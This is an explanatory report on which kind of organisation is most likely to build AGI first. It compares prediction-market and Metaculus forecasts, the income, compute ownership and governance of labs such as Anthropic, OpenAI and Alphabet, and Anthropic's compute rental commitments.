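# Which kinds of organisation are most likely to build AGI first: API-selling labs, large technology firms, states and others

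## What the question means and which organisations it covers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. No system is yet generally accepted as AGI, but a small number of companies, most of them American, are spending heavily to build one. They differ in how they earn money, where they get their computers and who can give them orders. Some depend on selling access to their models, others are advertising, retail or software businesses that also run an AI laboratory, and a few are research firms that sell almost nothing. A government could also build AGI or take over a company's work on it. Which kind of organisation builds AGI first matters because it will largely determine who holds the technology at the start and who could stop them from misusing it.

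Present AI systems run on models, which are very large sets of numbers (parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. In training, the developer produces a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters, often trillions of them, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, inference is a recurring cost because every use of an AI model takes computing power. Developers can also use more inference to get better answers, by letting the model work longer on a problem or by having it produce many candidate solutions and keeping the best. Training and inference both use compute, the computing capacity that developers get mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

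An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. The developer runs the model on machines it manages, and the customer's software sends it text and gets text back. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. In October 2026 OpenAI charged $2 for every million tokens a customer sent to its GPT-6.1 Sol model and $10 for every million the model wrote. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, gives $30 as the cost of a job with ten million tokens in and one million out. *How Anthropic makes money* cites the analyst Harrison Rolfes, who put the list price of a somewhat more expensive model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at roughly 0.0033 cents per generated word. Developers also sell much the same models by monthly subscription, through apps such as ChatGPT.

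### The wording of the Manifold market

A natural first step is to separate companies that sell models over an API from everyone else. In August 2024 a user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, opened a market whose title asks whether AGI will be built by a firm whose "primary product involves selling a model over an API". The market runs to 2040, and traders have put the chance at about two in three.

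The market's author gave OpenAI, Google Gemini and Anthropic as examples of sellers, and X.com, Tesla and Apple as contenders that do not sell model access. These examples do not fit the title, which refers to a company's *primary* product. Google is listed as a seller because it sells API access, but as one trader objected, its primary product is search. Another trader, who bet 7,000 of the site's play dollars on yes, argued that Google probably counted because OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's main product was ChatGPT on the web. If having an API is enough for Google, X would now count as a seller too, because its Grok models have one. The company behind Grok has also become part of SpaceX, a rocket maker. Someone asked whether "primary" meant the largest share of revenue. One trader would not bet without a ruling on Google, because Google was big enough to swing the market either way.

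That trader had a point. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) lists companies by name instead of using the label, and its forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent, about a 35 per cent chance, OpenAI 21 and Anthropic 18. Of these three, the API companies have a combined 74 per cent chance if Alphabet counts as one and 39 per cent if it doesn't.

I would be easy to blame this on one careless title, but the trouble lies in the label.

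The term "API-selling labs" does not specify whether a company must have built the model it sells. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer other developers' models through their cloud services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Taken literally, the term could include Amazon because it sells access to a model it did not build.

### Income, compute and control

The term "API company" combines three characteristics that can vary independently: where a company's income comes from, who owns its compute, and who has the final say over its decisions. No leading developer fits in every respect what the term probably suggests: a young firm that depends on model sales for income, rents its compute and answers to its investors.

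Grouping organisations by their main source of income gives the cleanest categories. An API-selling lab is a company that earns most of its income by selling access to its own models, whether by use or by subscription. Anthropic would qualify even if subscriptions were excluded, since Sacra's *Anthropic* attributes 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to usage-based charges and the other 21 per cent to subscriptions. OpenAI qualifies only if subscriptions count. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that business and consumer sales each bring in about half of its revenue, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, but the business half includes subscriptions for office staff as well as API fees. Early in the year, The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by 1 billion ARR last month* called the API's share of the total unclear.

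Different accounting methods make the comparison even less clear. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, so those sales add less to its reported revenue than they would to Anthropic's.

A large technology firm, as defined here, builds frontier models but earns most of its income from other products. Alphabet is a clear example. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* reports that Google sells more than $80 billion of advertising a quarter. By this definition Google is not an API company, although the Manifold list implies that it is.

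The organisations also differ in whether they own their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Until SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI that owned most of its compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. But much of that compute is not available to its laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other internal work, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out.

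Control is harder to judge from outside, and shareholdings are a poor guide to it. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering on 18 November, but the buyers of those shares will not run the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, has the general power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the stake of Amazon, a large backer, is capped at 12 per cent. Most of the shares that such business partners hold carry no votes.

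OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. OpenAI remains private and has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The table applies the tests to ten organisations as of late 2026. DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence publish no accounts, so their rows are less certain.

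| Organisation | Main income | Compute | Final control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees for its models, then subscriptions | Rents most of it | Trust elects most directors; founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and usage fees, some advertising | Rents most of it | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit |
| Alphabet | Advertising | Owns it | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes |
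| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Owns most, rents some | Shareholders at large; none has a majority |
| Meta | Advertising | Owns most, rents some | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | Owns it | Shareholders at large; none has a majority |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Satellite internet and launches; also rents out compute | Owns most of it | Elon Musk |
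| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud services | Owns most of it | A partnership of senior managers that nominates most directors |
| DeepSeek | Undisclosed; sells cheap API access | Owns some; full extent undisclosed | Liang Wenfeng, its founder |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors' money; its founders planned no product before superintelligence | Rents, with Google as a supplier | Its founder Ilya Sutskever and private investors, on undisclosed terms |

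Organisations that are alike in one respect often differ in another. Anthropic belongs with OpenAI by source of income, but its founders' voting power gives it something in common with Meta and SpaceX. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) makes the same comparison. The companies also depend on one another. Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute and sells a competing model. The State of AI, an industry site, describes a reported commitment by Anthropic to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for compute through 2029. If that is right, SpaceX stands to earn about $15 billion a year from a direct rival of its own AI division.

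None of the ten is a state project, meaning AGI development that a government owns or directs rather than only regulates or buys from. Partial state ownership could make that distinction less clear. According to Sacra's profile of OpenAI, the company was in preliminary talks in July 2026 about giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, with no agreement and no details on voting rights. A stake of that size would hardly let a government direct the research. The Manifold market allows for AGI from an entity other than a company, and a state project would presumably resolve it as a no.

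### What counts as first

A developer builds a model before announcing it, and usually announces it before selling it widely. The leading developers use unreleased models internally, so one of them could have AGI while its customers were still paying for something weaker. Whoever builds AGI first holds the capability, but forecasting sites can settle their questions only on what becomes public. This biases the questions towards companies with a reason to announce AGI and away from developers such as a secret government programme.

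An API company might never sell its AGI through the API. Under the rules of a separate Manifold market, *Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cut API access to their text models*, a developer that withdraws its best model but keeps selling a mid-tier one has not cut off access. A developer might also sell a model to only some customers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, according to Sacra, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only to participants in trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. If that model had been AGI, its date of first sale would depend on whether those participants counted as customers.

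A company's classification can go out of date between building AGI and announcing it. One Manifold trader asked whether the market would use the company's primary product at the time of the public announcement, and the market's rules give no date. OpenAI was still preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, and by August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is a small part of OpenAI's income, but it shows how quickly a company's sources of income can change.

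It may not even be obvious who built the first AGI. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the model or train it further. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If a product like this qualified as AGI but the underlying model did not, both companies would have a claim to having built it.

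Definitions of AGI also differ in the threshold they set. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines AGI as a potential future system that equals or surpasses human performance "on all or almost all cognitive tasks". The Manifold market requires a single model that can solve any "Human-complete" task. A trader who looked up the term found one offhand remark on a web forum and a blog post from 2016, and asked for a definition that would exclude Claude Opus 4.6. The term presumably borrows from complexity theory, where a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. On that reading, the model must be able to do the hardest tasks people can do, without the exceptions that "almost all" allows.

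Suppose a large technology firm links a dozen specialised models, and the combined system can do almost everything a skilled professional can. A year later, an API-selling lab trains one model that can do all of that and the remaining tasks. The technology firm would be first by the interim report's definition, and the lab by Manifold's. Some real systems are already hard to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological data for 21 hours. Whether such a group is "a single model" depends on whether one counts sets of parameters or running agents.

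Neither definition sets a limit on cost, which could matter just as much. A firm with chips to spare might reach human performance by running thousands of attempts at each task and keeping the best, at a price no customer would pay. A lab that depends on sales might reach the same level some months later for less than a human salary. If AGI has to be cheap enough to do people's jobs, the lab would count as having built it first.

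## What forecasters expect

Most people who publish forecasts about AGI expect a company to build it first. They consider a government much less likely to do so, and a university very unlikely. They disagree more about which company it will be, and therefore about whether it will be one that depends on selling its models for revenue.

Forecasts by type of organisation come mainly from Metaculus, a site whose users earn points for accuracy. It asks separate yes-or-no questions about whether the research group that develops the first AGI will be of a given type. In late October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a for-profit corporation an 87 per cent chance (129 forecasters) and a government project 11 per cent (97 forecasters). The latest figures for the other types are older, at 8 per cent for a non-profit in July 2025 and 3 per cent for a university on Metaculus in December 2024 (91 forecasters).

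These four figures add up to 109 per cent. Their different dates do not explain the excess, since the corporation, government and non-profit questions alone added up to 109 per cent in July 2025. Different people answer each question, so their answers need not be consistent. The outcomes can also overlap, since both the corporation and government questions might resolve as yes if a government nationalised a company and left it running for profit. It is harder to explain why, in December 2024, Metaculus had a "nationalized organization" at 12 per cent and a government project at 10. Those figures are consistent only if some nationalised companies would not count as government projects.

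The forecast for non-profits is hard to interpret because a non-profit controls OpenAI. In December 2024 the median answer was 10 per cent but the mean was 18, so a minority of the 71 forecasters must have given much higher odds, perhaps because they counted OpenAI as a non-profit. Most forecasters evidently did not, because later in 2025, on a separate question about individual companies, forecasters gave OpenAI alone about 21 per cent, well above the 8 per cent for all non-profits. The 87 per cent for for-profit corporations therefore depends partly on how people classify OpenAI.

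Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) concerns a different milestone from AGI, usually understood as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In July 2025 its forecasters gave for-profit groups 76 per cent, governments 15, non-profits and the open-source community 5 each, universities 4 and others 1. These figures add up to 106 per cent, and scaling them to 100 would give for-profit groups 72 and governments 14. Either way, the for-profit share is well below the 90 per cent that companies had on the AGI question at the time. Transformative AI might arrive later than AGI, which would give governments longer to step in. The question also has an open-source option, which some forecasters could choose for companies that publish their models.

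The forecast probability that a government will build AGI first has barely moved. Metaculus had it at 10 per cent early in 2025, with the middle half of forecasters between 6 and 15 per cent. Metaculus users also expect a Manhattan-style project to build AGI to start in early 2028, about two years before their median date for AGI. Both forecasts can be right if such a project mostly pays companies to do the work, or starts too late to catch up with them. Few people may have considered the two forecasts together. In June 2026, only three forecasters had answered a Metaculus question on whether AI companies would be nationalised before 2030.

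### Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

Metaculus opened its question about individual companies on 7 August 2025. The odds had hardly moved by November, when Anthropic was still third at 17.7 per cent. By June 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with Alphabet at 33.1 per cent, Anthropic at 26.4 and OpenAI at 21.6.

Press coverage swung much more than the forecasts did. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described OpenAI as looking unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, Google as the front-runner after that, and Anthropic as the leader by spring. On Metaculus, Alphabet led in both November and June, and OpenAI's share was almost the same in both months. Anthropic gained nearly 9 percentage points, only 2 of them from Alphabet and the rest from those outside the top three, whose combined share fell from about 26 per cent to 19.

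In June 2026, forecasters gave the two labs classed as API sellers by their main source of income a combined 48 per cent chance of building AGI first, up from 39 per cent in November. Alphabet, a large technology firm, was the most likely single winner at 33 per cent. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX, Chinese companies, governments and newcomers shared the remaining 19 per cent.

### Reconciling Metaculus with the API market

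Manifold's market on API companies stood at 67 per cent in April 2026, with 88 traders. The June figures on Metaculus imply 81 per cent if Google counts as an API company and 48 per cent if it does not. Manifold's price lies between the two, as one would expect if traders were unsure whether the market's creator would count Google.

Suppose that traders on Manifold saw the race exactly as forecasters on Metaculus did. If *w* is the chance that Google counts, then

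0.48 + 0.33*w* = 0.67

and *w* is about 0.57. Traders would have had to think it slightly more likely than not that Google counts.

That answer is fragile, partly because it combines a Manifold price from April with company odds from June. With the November odds, before Anthropic's rise, *w* would be 0.79. The calculation also assumes that no company outside the top three could make the market resolve as yes, although several of those companies sell API access. If half of the remaining 19 per cent belonged to companies that could, *w* would drop to 0.29.

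The deadline matters even more, because Manifold's market runs only to 2040, while Metaculus forecasters were estimating who builds AGI whenever it comes. In June 2026 the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system ran from March 2029 to June 2041, which implies a more than one-in-four chance of no AGI by the end of 2040. If the market resolves as no in that case, and the odds between companies do not depend on the date, the three favourites together would justify a price of at most 61 per cent, even if Google certainly counted. No value of *w* would then explain the market's price of 67 per cent. Either traders expected AGI sooner, or they counted other companies, or the price was too high.

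So 57 per cent is a poor estimate of what traders believed about Google. The ruling on Google still makes a difference of 33 points, while the largest change for any company between November and June was 9 points.

### Small crowds and distant dates

A second market, Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, can be compared directly with the Metaculus company question. In November 2025 the market had 60 traders, and the Metaculus question had almost the same number of forecasters.

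| Developer | Metaculus, November 2025 | Manifold, November 2025 | Metaculus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 35.2% | 24% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 29% (with Microsoft) | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 12% | 26.4% |
| Everyone else | 25.6% | about 36% | 18.9% |

Two small crowds differed by 11 points on Alphabet in the same month and had different favourites. Manifold users also disagreed among themselves. The Information reported that two of the site's markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first.

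Part of the gap comes from the rules. The Manifold market combines OpenAI, an API-selling lab, and Microsoft, a large technology firm, into one option. It also resolves to whoever *reveals* AGI first. If nobody has by 2030, it resolves to whoever has made the most progress, so some traders are betting on who will look furthest ahead at the end of 2029. Its rule on partnerships is clearer than most. If Meta bought Anthropic and funded all its work, Anthropic would still win as long as it led the research. Likewise, government funding does not turn a private company's work into a government project. Under these rules, traders gave governments a 9 per cent chance, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers 0.7 per cent combined.

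With so few forecasters, a handful of newcomers can change the result. Between November 2025 and June 2026 the number of forecasters on the Metaculus company question grew from 61 to 78. If the published figure were a simple average, 17 newcomers who each gave Anthropic 58 per cent could have produced the entire rise in Anthropic's figure. Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, so fewer newcomers or lower forecasts might have been enough. By late October 98 people had answered, while about 1,900, roughly 20 times as many, have forecast *when* the first general AI system will arrive.

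Manifold's traders also have little incentive to correct a wrong price. They stake play money, and those who bet on the API market may have to wait until 2040 to collect. Someone certain in April 2026 that the answer was yes could have bought at 67 and earned about 3 per cent a year if the market ran its full course. Real money has gone to narrower questions that resolve sooner. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year at 11 to 15 per cent.

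Metaculus has until January 2076 to resolve its company question and until the end of 2099 to resolve its corporation and government questions. All three could resolve soon after the first general AI system appears, and on 5 December 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for that date was 29 April 2030. Until one resolves, nobody can check these forecasters' record on who builds AGI, and a user who answered in 2022 and has not updated their forecast since faces no noticeable penalty.

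A ten-point difference between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one is more likely to be first. The gap between companies and other organisations is much more reliable. Forecasters on both sites give governments between 9 and 15 per cent, although the rules and milestones differ, and never give universities more than 5 per cent.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

Researchers had counted AGI projects before Metaculus users began forecasting who would build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects, mostly at companies and universities. Its publisher, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists the three largest as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic consortium. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald,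 Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects. Its search also covered a database of start-ups and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 25 projects from 2017 that the original survey had missed.

| Institution | 2017, as first surveyed (45 projects) | 2017, with later finds (70) | 2020 (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University or other academic body | 20 | 21 | 15 |
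| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-profit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the number of projects because a few projects belong to two types. The count of private-company projects more than tripled in three years, mostly because the first search had missed 21 of the 28 added projects, which already existed in 2017. The number of academic projects did fall, which Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute mainly to project leaders moving to other work or retiring.

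These counts were a poor guide to what forecasters now expect. Universities had about a fifth of the projects in 2020, but forecasters now give them a 3 or 4 per cent chance. Public corporations had a twelfth, and one of them, Alphabet, is now the favourite. A count gives a five-person start-up the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. Size was a better guide but not a reliable one. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, another academic project, based in Lausanne. DeepMind and OpenAI are still among the favourites, but both brain projects have ended.

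Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless their stated goal was to build AGI. There were too many to survey individually, and researchers disagreed about whether the method, which all the present leaders use, could lead to AGI at all. Because the survey relied on declared intentions, it was bound to include many small groups with unusual theories and to miss firms that were building the relevant skills for other reasons, such as Amazon and Alibaba, neither of which is among the 72.

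Some organisations have changed type. The 2017 survey listed OpenAI as a non-profit, and the 2020 survey listed it as both a non-profit and a private corporation. Anthropic has since moved from private to public through a share sale. If the leading organisation changes its legal form, a forecast by type can fail even if nobody overtakes that organisation.

The surveys and the later forecasts agree about governments. In 2020, only two projects were run entirely within a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. They did not try to assess secret programmes. Even among ordinary projects, six that were active in 2017 became public only later, and the team estimated that about as many were hidden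 in 2020.

The surveys could not include organisations that did not yet exist. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence came later. A forecaster in 2020 could have counted Anthropic only under "other", and could easily have underrated its chances. Six years later, forecasters gave it about one chance in four. In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave "other" 10.5 per cent, which looks low given how quickly Anthropic rose. A low figure could be justified because newcomers now have less time. If AGI arrives around 2030, a company founded today would have to overtake Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic in about half the time Anthropic took to catch up with the other two.

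## Computing power: who owns it, who rents it and who uses it

Alphabet is the forecasters' favourite, and the usual argument for it starts with its data centres. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute, although better algorithms can substitute for some of it. A laboratory with more chips can also test more ideas at once. This should favour the large technology firms, which can buy hundreds of thousands of chips with the profits from their existing businesses.

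According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Most of that money buys data centres and chips, though Amazon's total also covers warehouses. Since January, Amazon and Google have each added $20 billion to their plans for the year, and Meta has raised the bottom of its range by $20 billion and the top by $10 billion. Microsoft now plans to spend $170 billion, up from a January estimate of at least $140 billion.

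| Company | Planned capital spending for 2026, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at triple its 2025 spending. Comparing this with the large firms' $720 billion somewhat overstates the firms' lead, because the chips they buy work for several years, while OpenAI's $50 billion mostly rents compute for one year. Some of the $720 billion also pays for data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic to use.

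Owners also pay less for compute. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) infers that Google DeepMind pays less than half of what a lab pays to rent equivalent Nvidia chips.

The discussion above covers only who owns the chips. A chip that Google owns may be training Gemini, ranking advertisements or running Claude for Anthropic, and only training Gemini does much to bring Google closer to AGI.

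### What each laboratory uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each chip is rated to perform.

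| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The two API-selling labs together had about 2.9 million, and the three divisions of larger firms had about 3.2 million. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind's median is lower than OpenAI's.

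The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates how many chips would draw that much power, assuming that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate.

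The estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate is a weak basis, and this one is hard to reconcile with reported spending. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If compute had been proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had roughly 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Spending may understate Anthropic's compute, because its fleet may have grown late in the year and it relies heavily on chips that cost less than Nvidia's. A total of only 730,000 is also hard to believe because Epoch AI counts some 470,000 H100-equivalents at a single Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic was probably using alone.

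The estimate for DeepMind depends on what Google does with its own chips. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent were up and running, or 3.42 million. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research account for 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, so DeepMind's share of the whole is

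0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

and 46 per cent of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. At 51 per cent DeepMind would have matched OpenAI, so nobody outside the companies can say which was ahead.

The figure for Meta is based on a similar guess, that about half of its chips serve its AI laboratory and the rest are used to recommend posts and advertisements. The range for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because most of its chips were at two sites in Memphis that Epoch AI has studied closely.

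These totals include compute used to serve customers, which matters less for reaching AGI than compute available for research. OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between the two in 2025. DeepMind may have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI, since it pays much less per chip.

### The compute that no frontier lab was using

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, which puts OpenAI's share at 11 per cent, and about 12 million if it takes six, which puts its share above 14 per cent.

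The five developers together probably used less than half. The medians published in September add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million. If installation took the longer time, the share would be close to half, although Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips. The rest of the computing power went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI, such as models for images and biology.

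This weakens the case for the large firms, since a lab with money can rent capacity that other businesses now use. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. But the capacity that labs can take over is limited. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips, unless they outbid Google and Meta for the chips those firms use in their own products.

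Anthropic has kept growing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well above its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so the gap between the two has probably narrowed since Epoch AI's snapshot, though Anthropic has paid unusually high prices for some of the extra capacity.

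### How a lab rents

*Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic usually commits to computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. Demand is hard to forecast that far ahead. A lab that books too little capacity has to ration its customers, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. Booking too much may leave it unable to pay, a risk against which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth", according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

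The contracts put much of this risk on the lab. Under a take-or-pay agreement, the customer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has three such agreements, together worth at least $276.2 billion, and a looser agreement with SpaceX.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
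| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not remedy it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | As above, or for any part that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in early 2027 |

These are well under half of what Anthropic has signed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion by the company's filing of 10 November, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Leases with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helped design Google's TPUs, make up almost a third of the total, and an agreement with Oracle is worth more than $100 billion.

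About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. The company expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised a further $91.6 billion from its public share sale, so the first year's bills look manageable. Paying the later bills depends on sales it has not yet made, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

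Signing a contract does not guarantee chips. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments could still be cancelled, either because one side can end the contract or because the supplier has yet to secure money, premises or permits. One supplier, Lambda, will lose $34.9 billion of business if it cannot secure the lease on a building. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027. A credit squeeze on data centre builders would therefore do most of its damage after that.

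When demand exceeds the compute a lab has booked, the lab has to buy more at short notice. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, buying $5.0 billion of short-term compute, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. The company said in its filing that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under long-term contracts. Compute cost 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

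Much of that money probably went to SpaceX. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Further deals made by October will raise this to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX $5.0 billion in the third quarter.

OpenAI has signed up for a similar amount, but less is public about the terms, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investors' tally of signed compute contracts, lists $730.4 billion for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic, less than Anthropic's own total. Microsoft and Meta also rent capacity, with $70.9 billion and $65.2 billion in the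 tally, because they cannot build fast enough for their own needs. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October after deliveries of rented capacity ran late.

### Landlords with shares and competing models

Anthropic rents computing power from companies that own part of it and compete with it. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought about $26.0 billion of its shares alongside its public offering. These shares carry no votes, like most of those its business partners hold.

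Suppliers also gain influence through the conditions they attach to their money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the main ones. Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares in March and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, depending on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in some of its compute contracts. That further commitment falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares in the public offering. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under their agreements. Anthropic can use Broadcom's $42 billion of credit only to pay rent on Broadcom's own equipment, and Rijo reports that the interest is 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic is in breach.

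When a lab raises money from the companies that rent it computing power, most of that money goes back to them as rent. This makes it easier to finance a very large number of chips, but Google or Amazon could also withhold funds if Anthropic's growth slowed, just when it needed them most.

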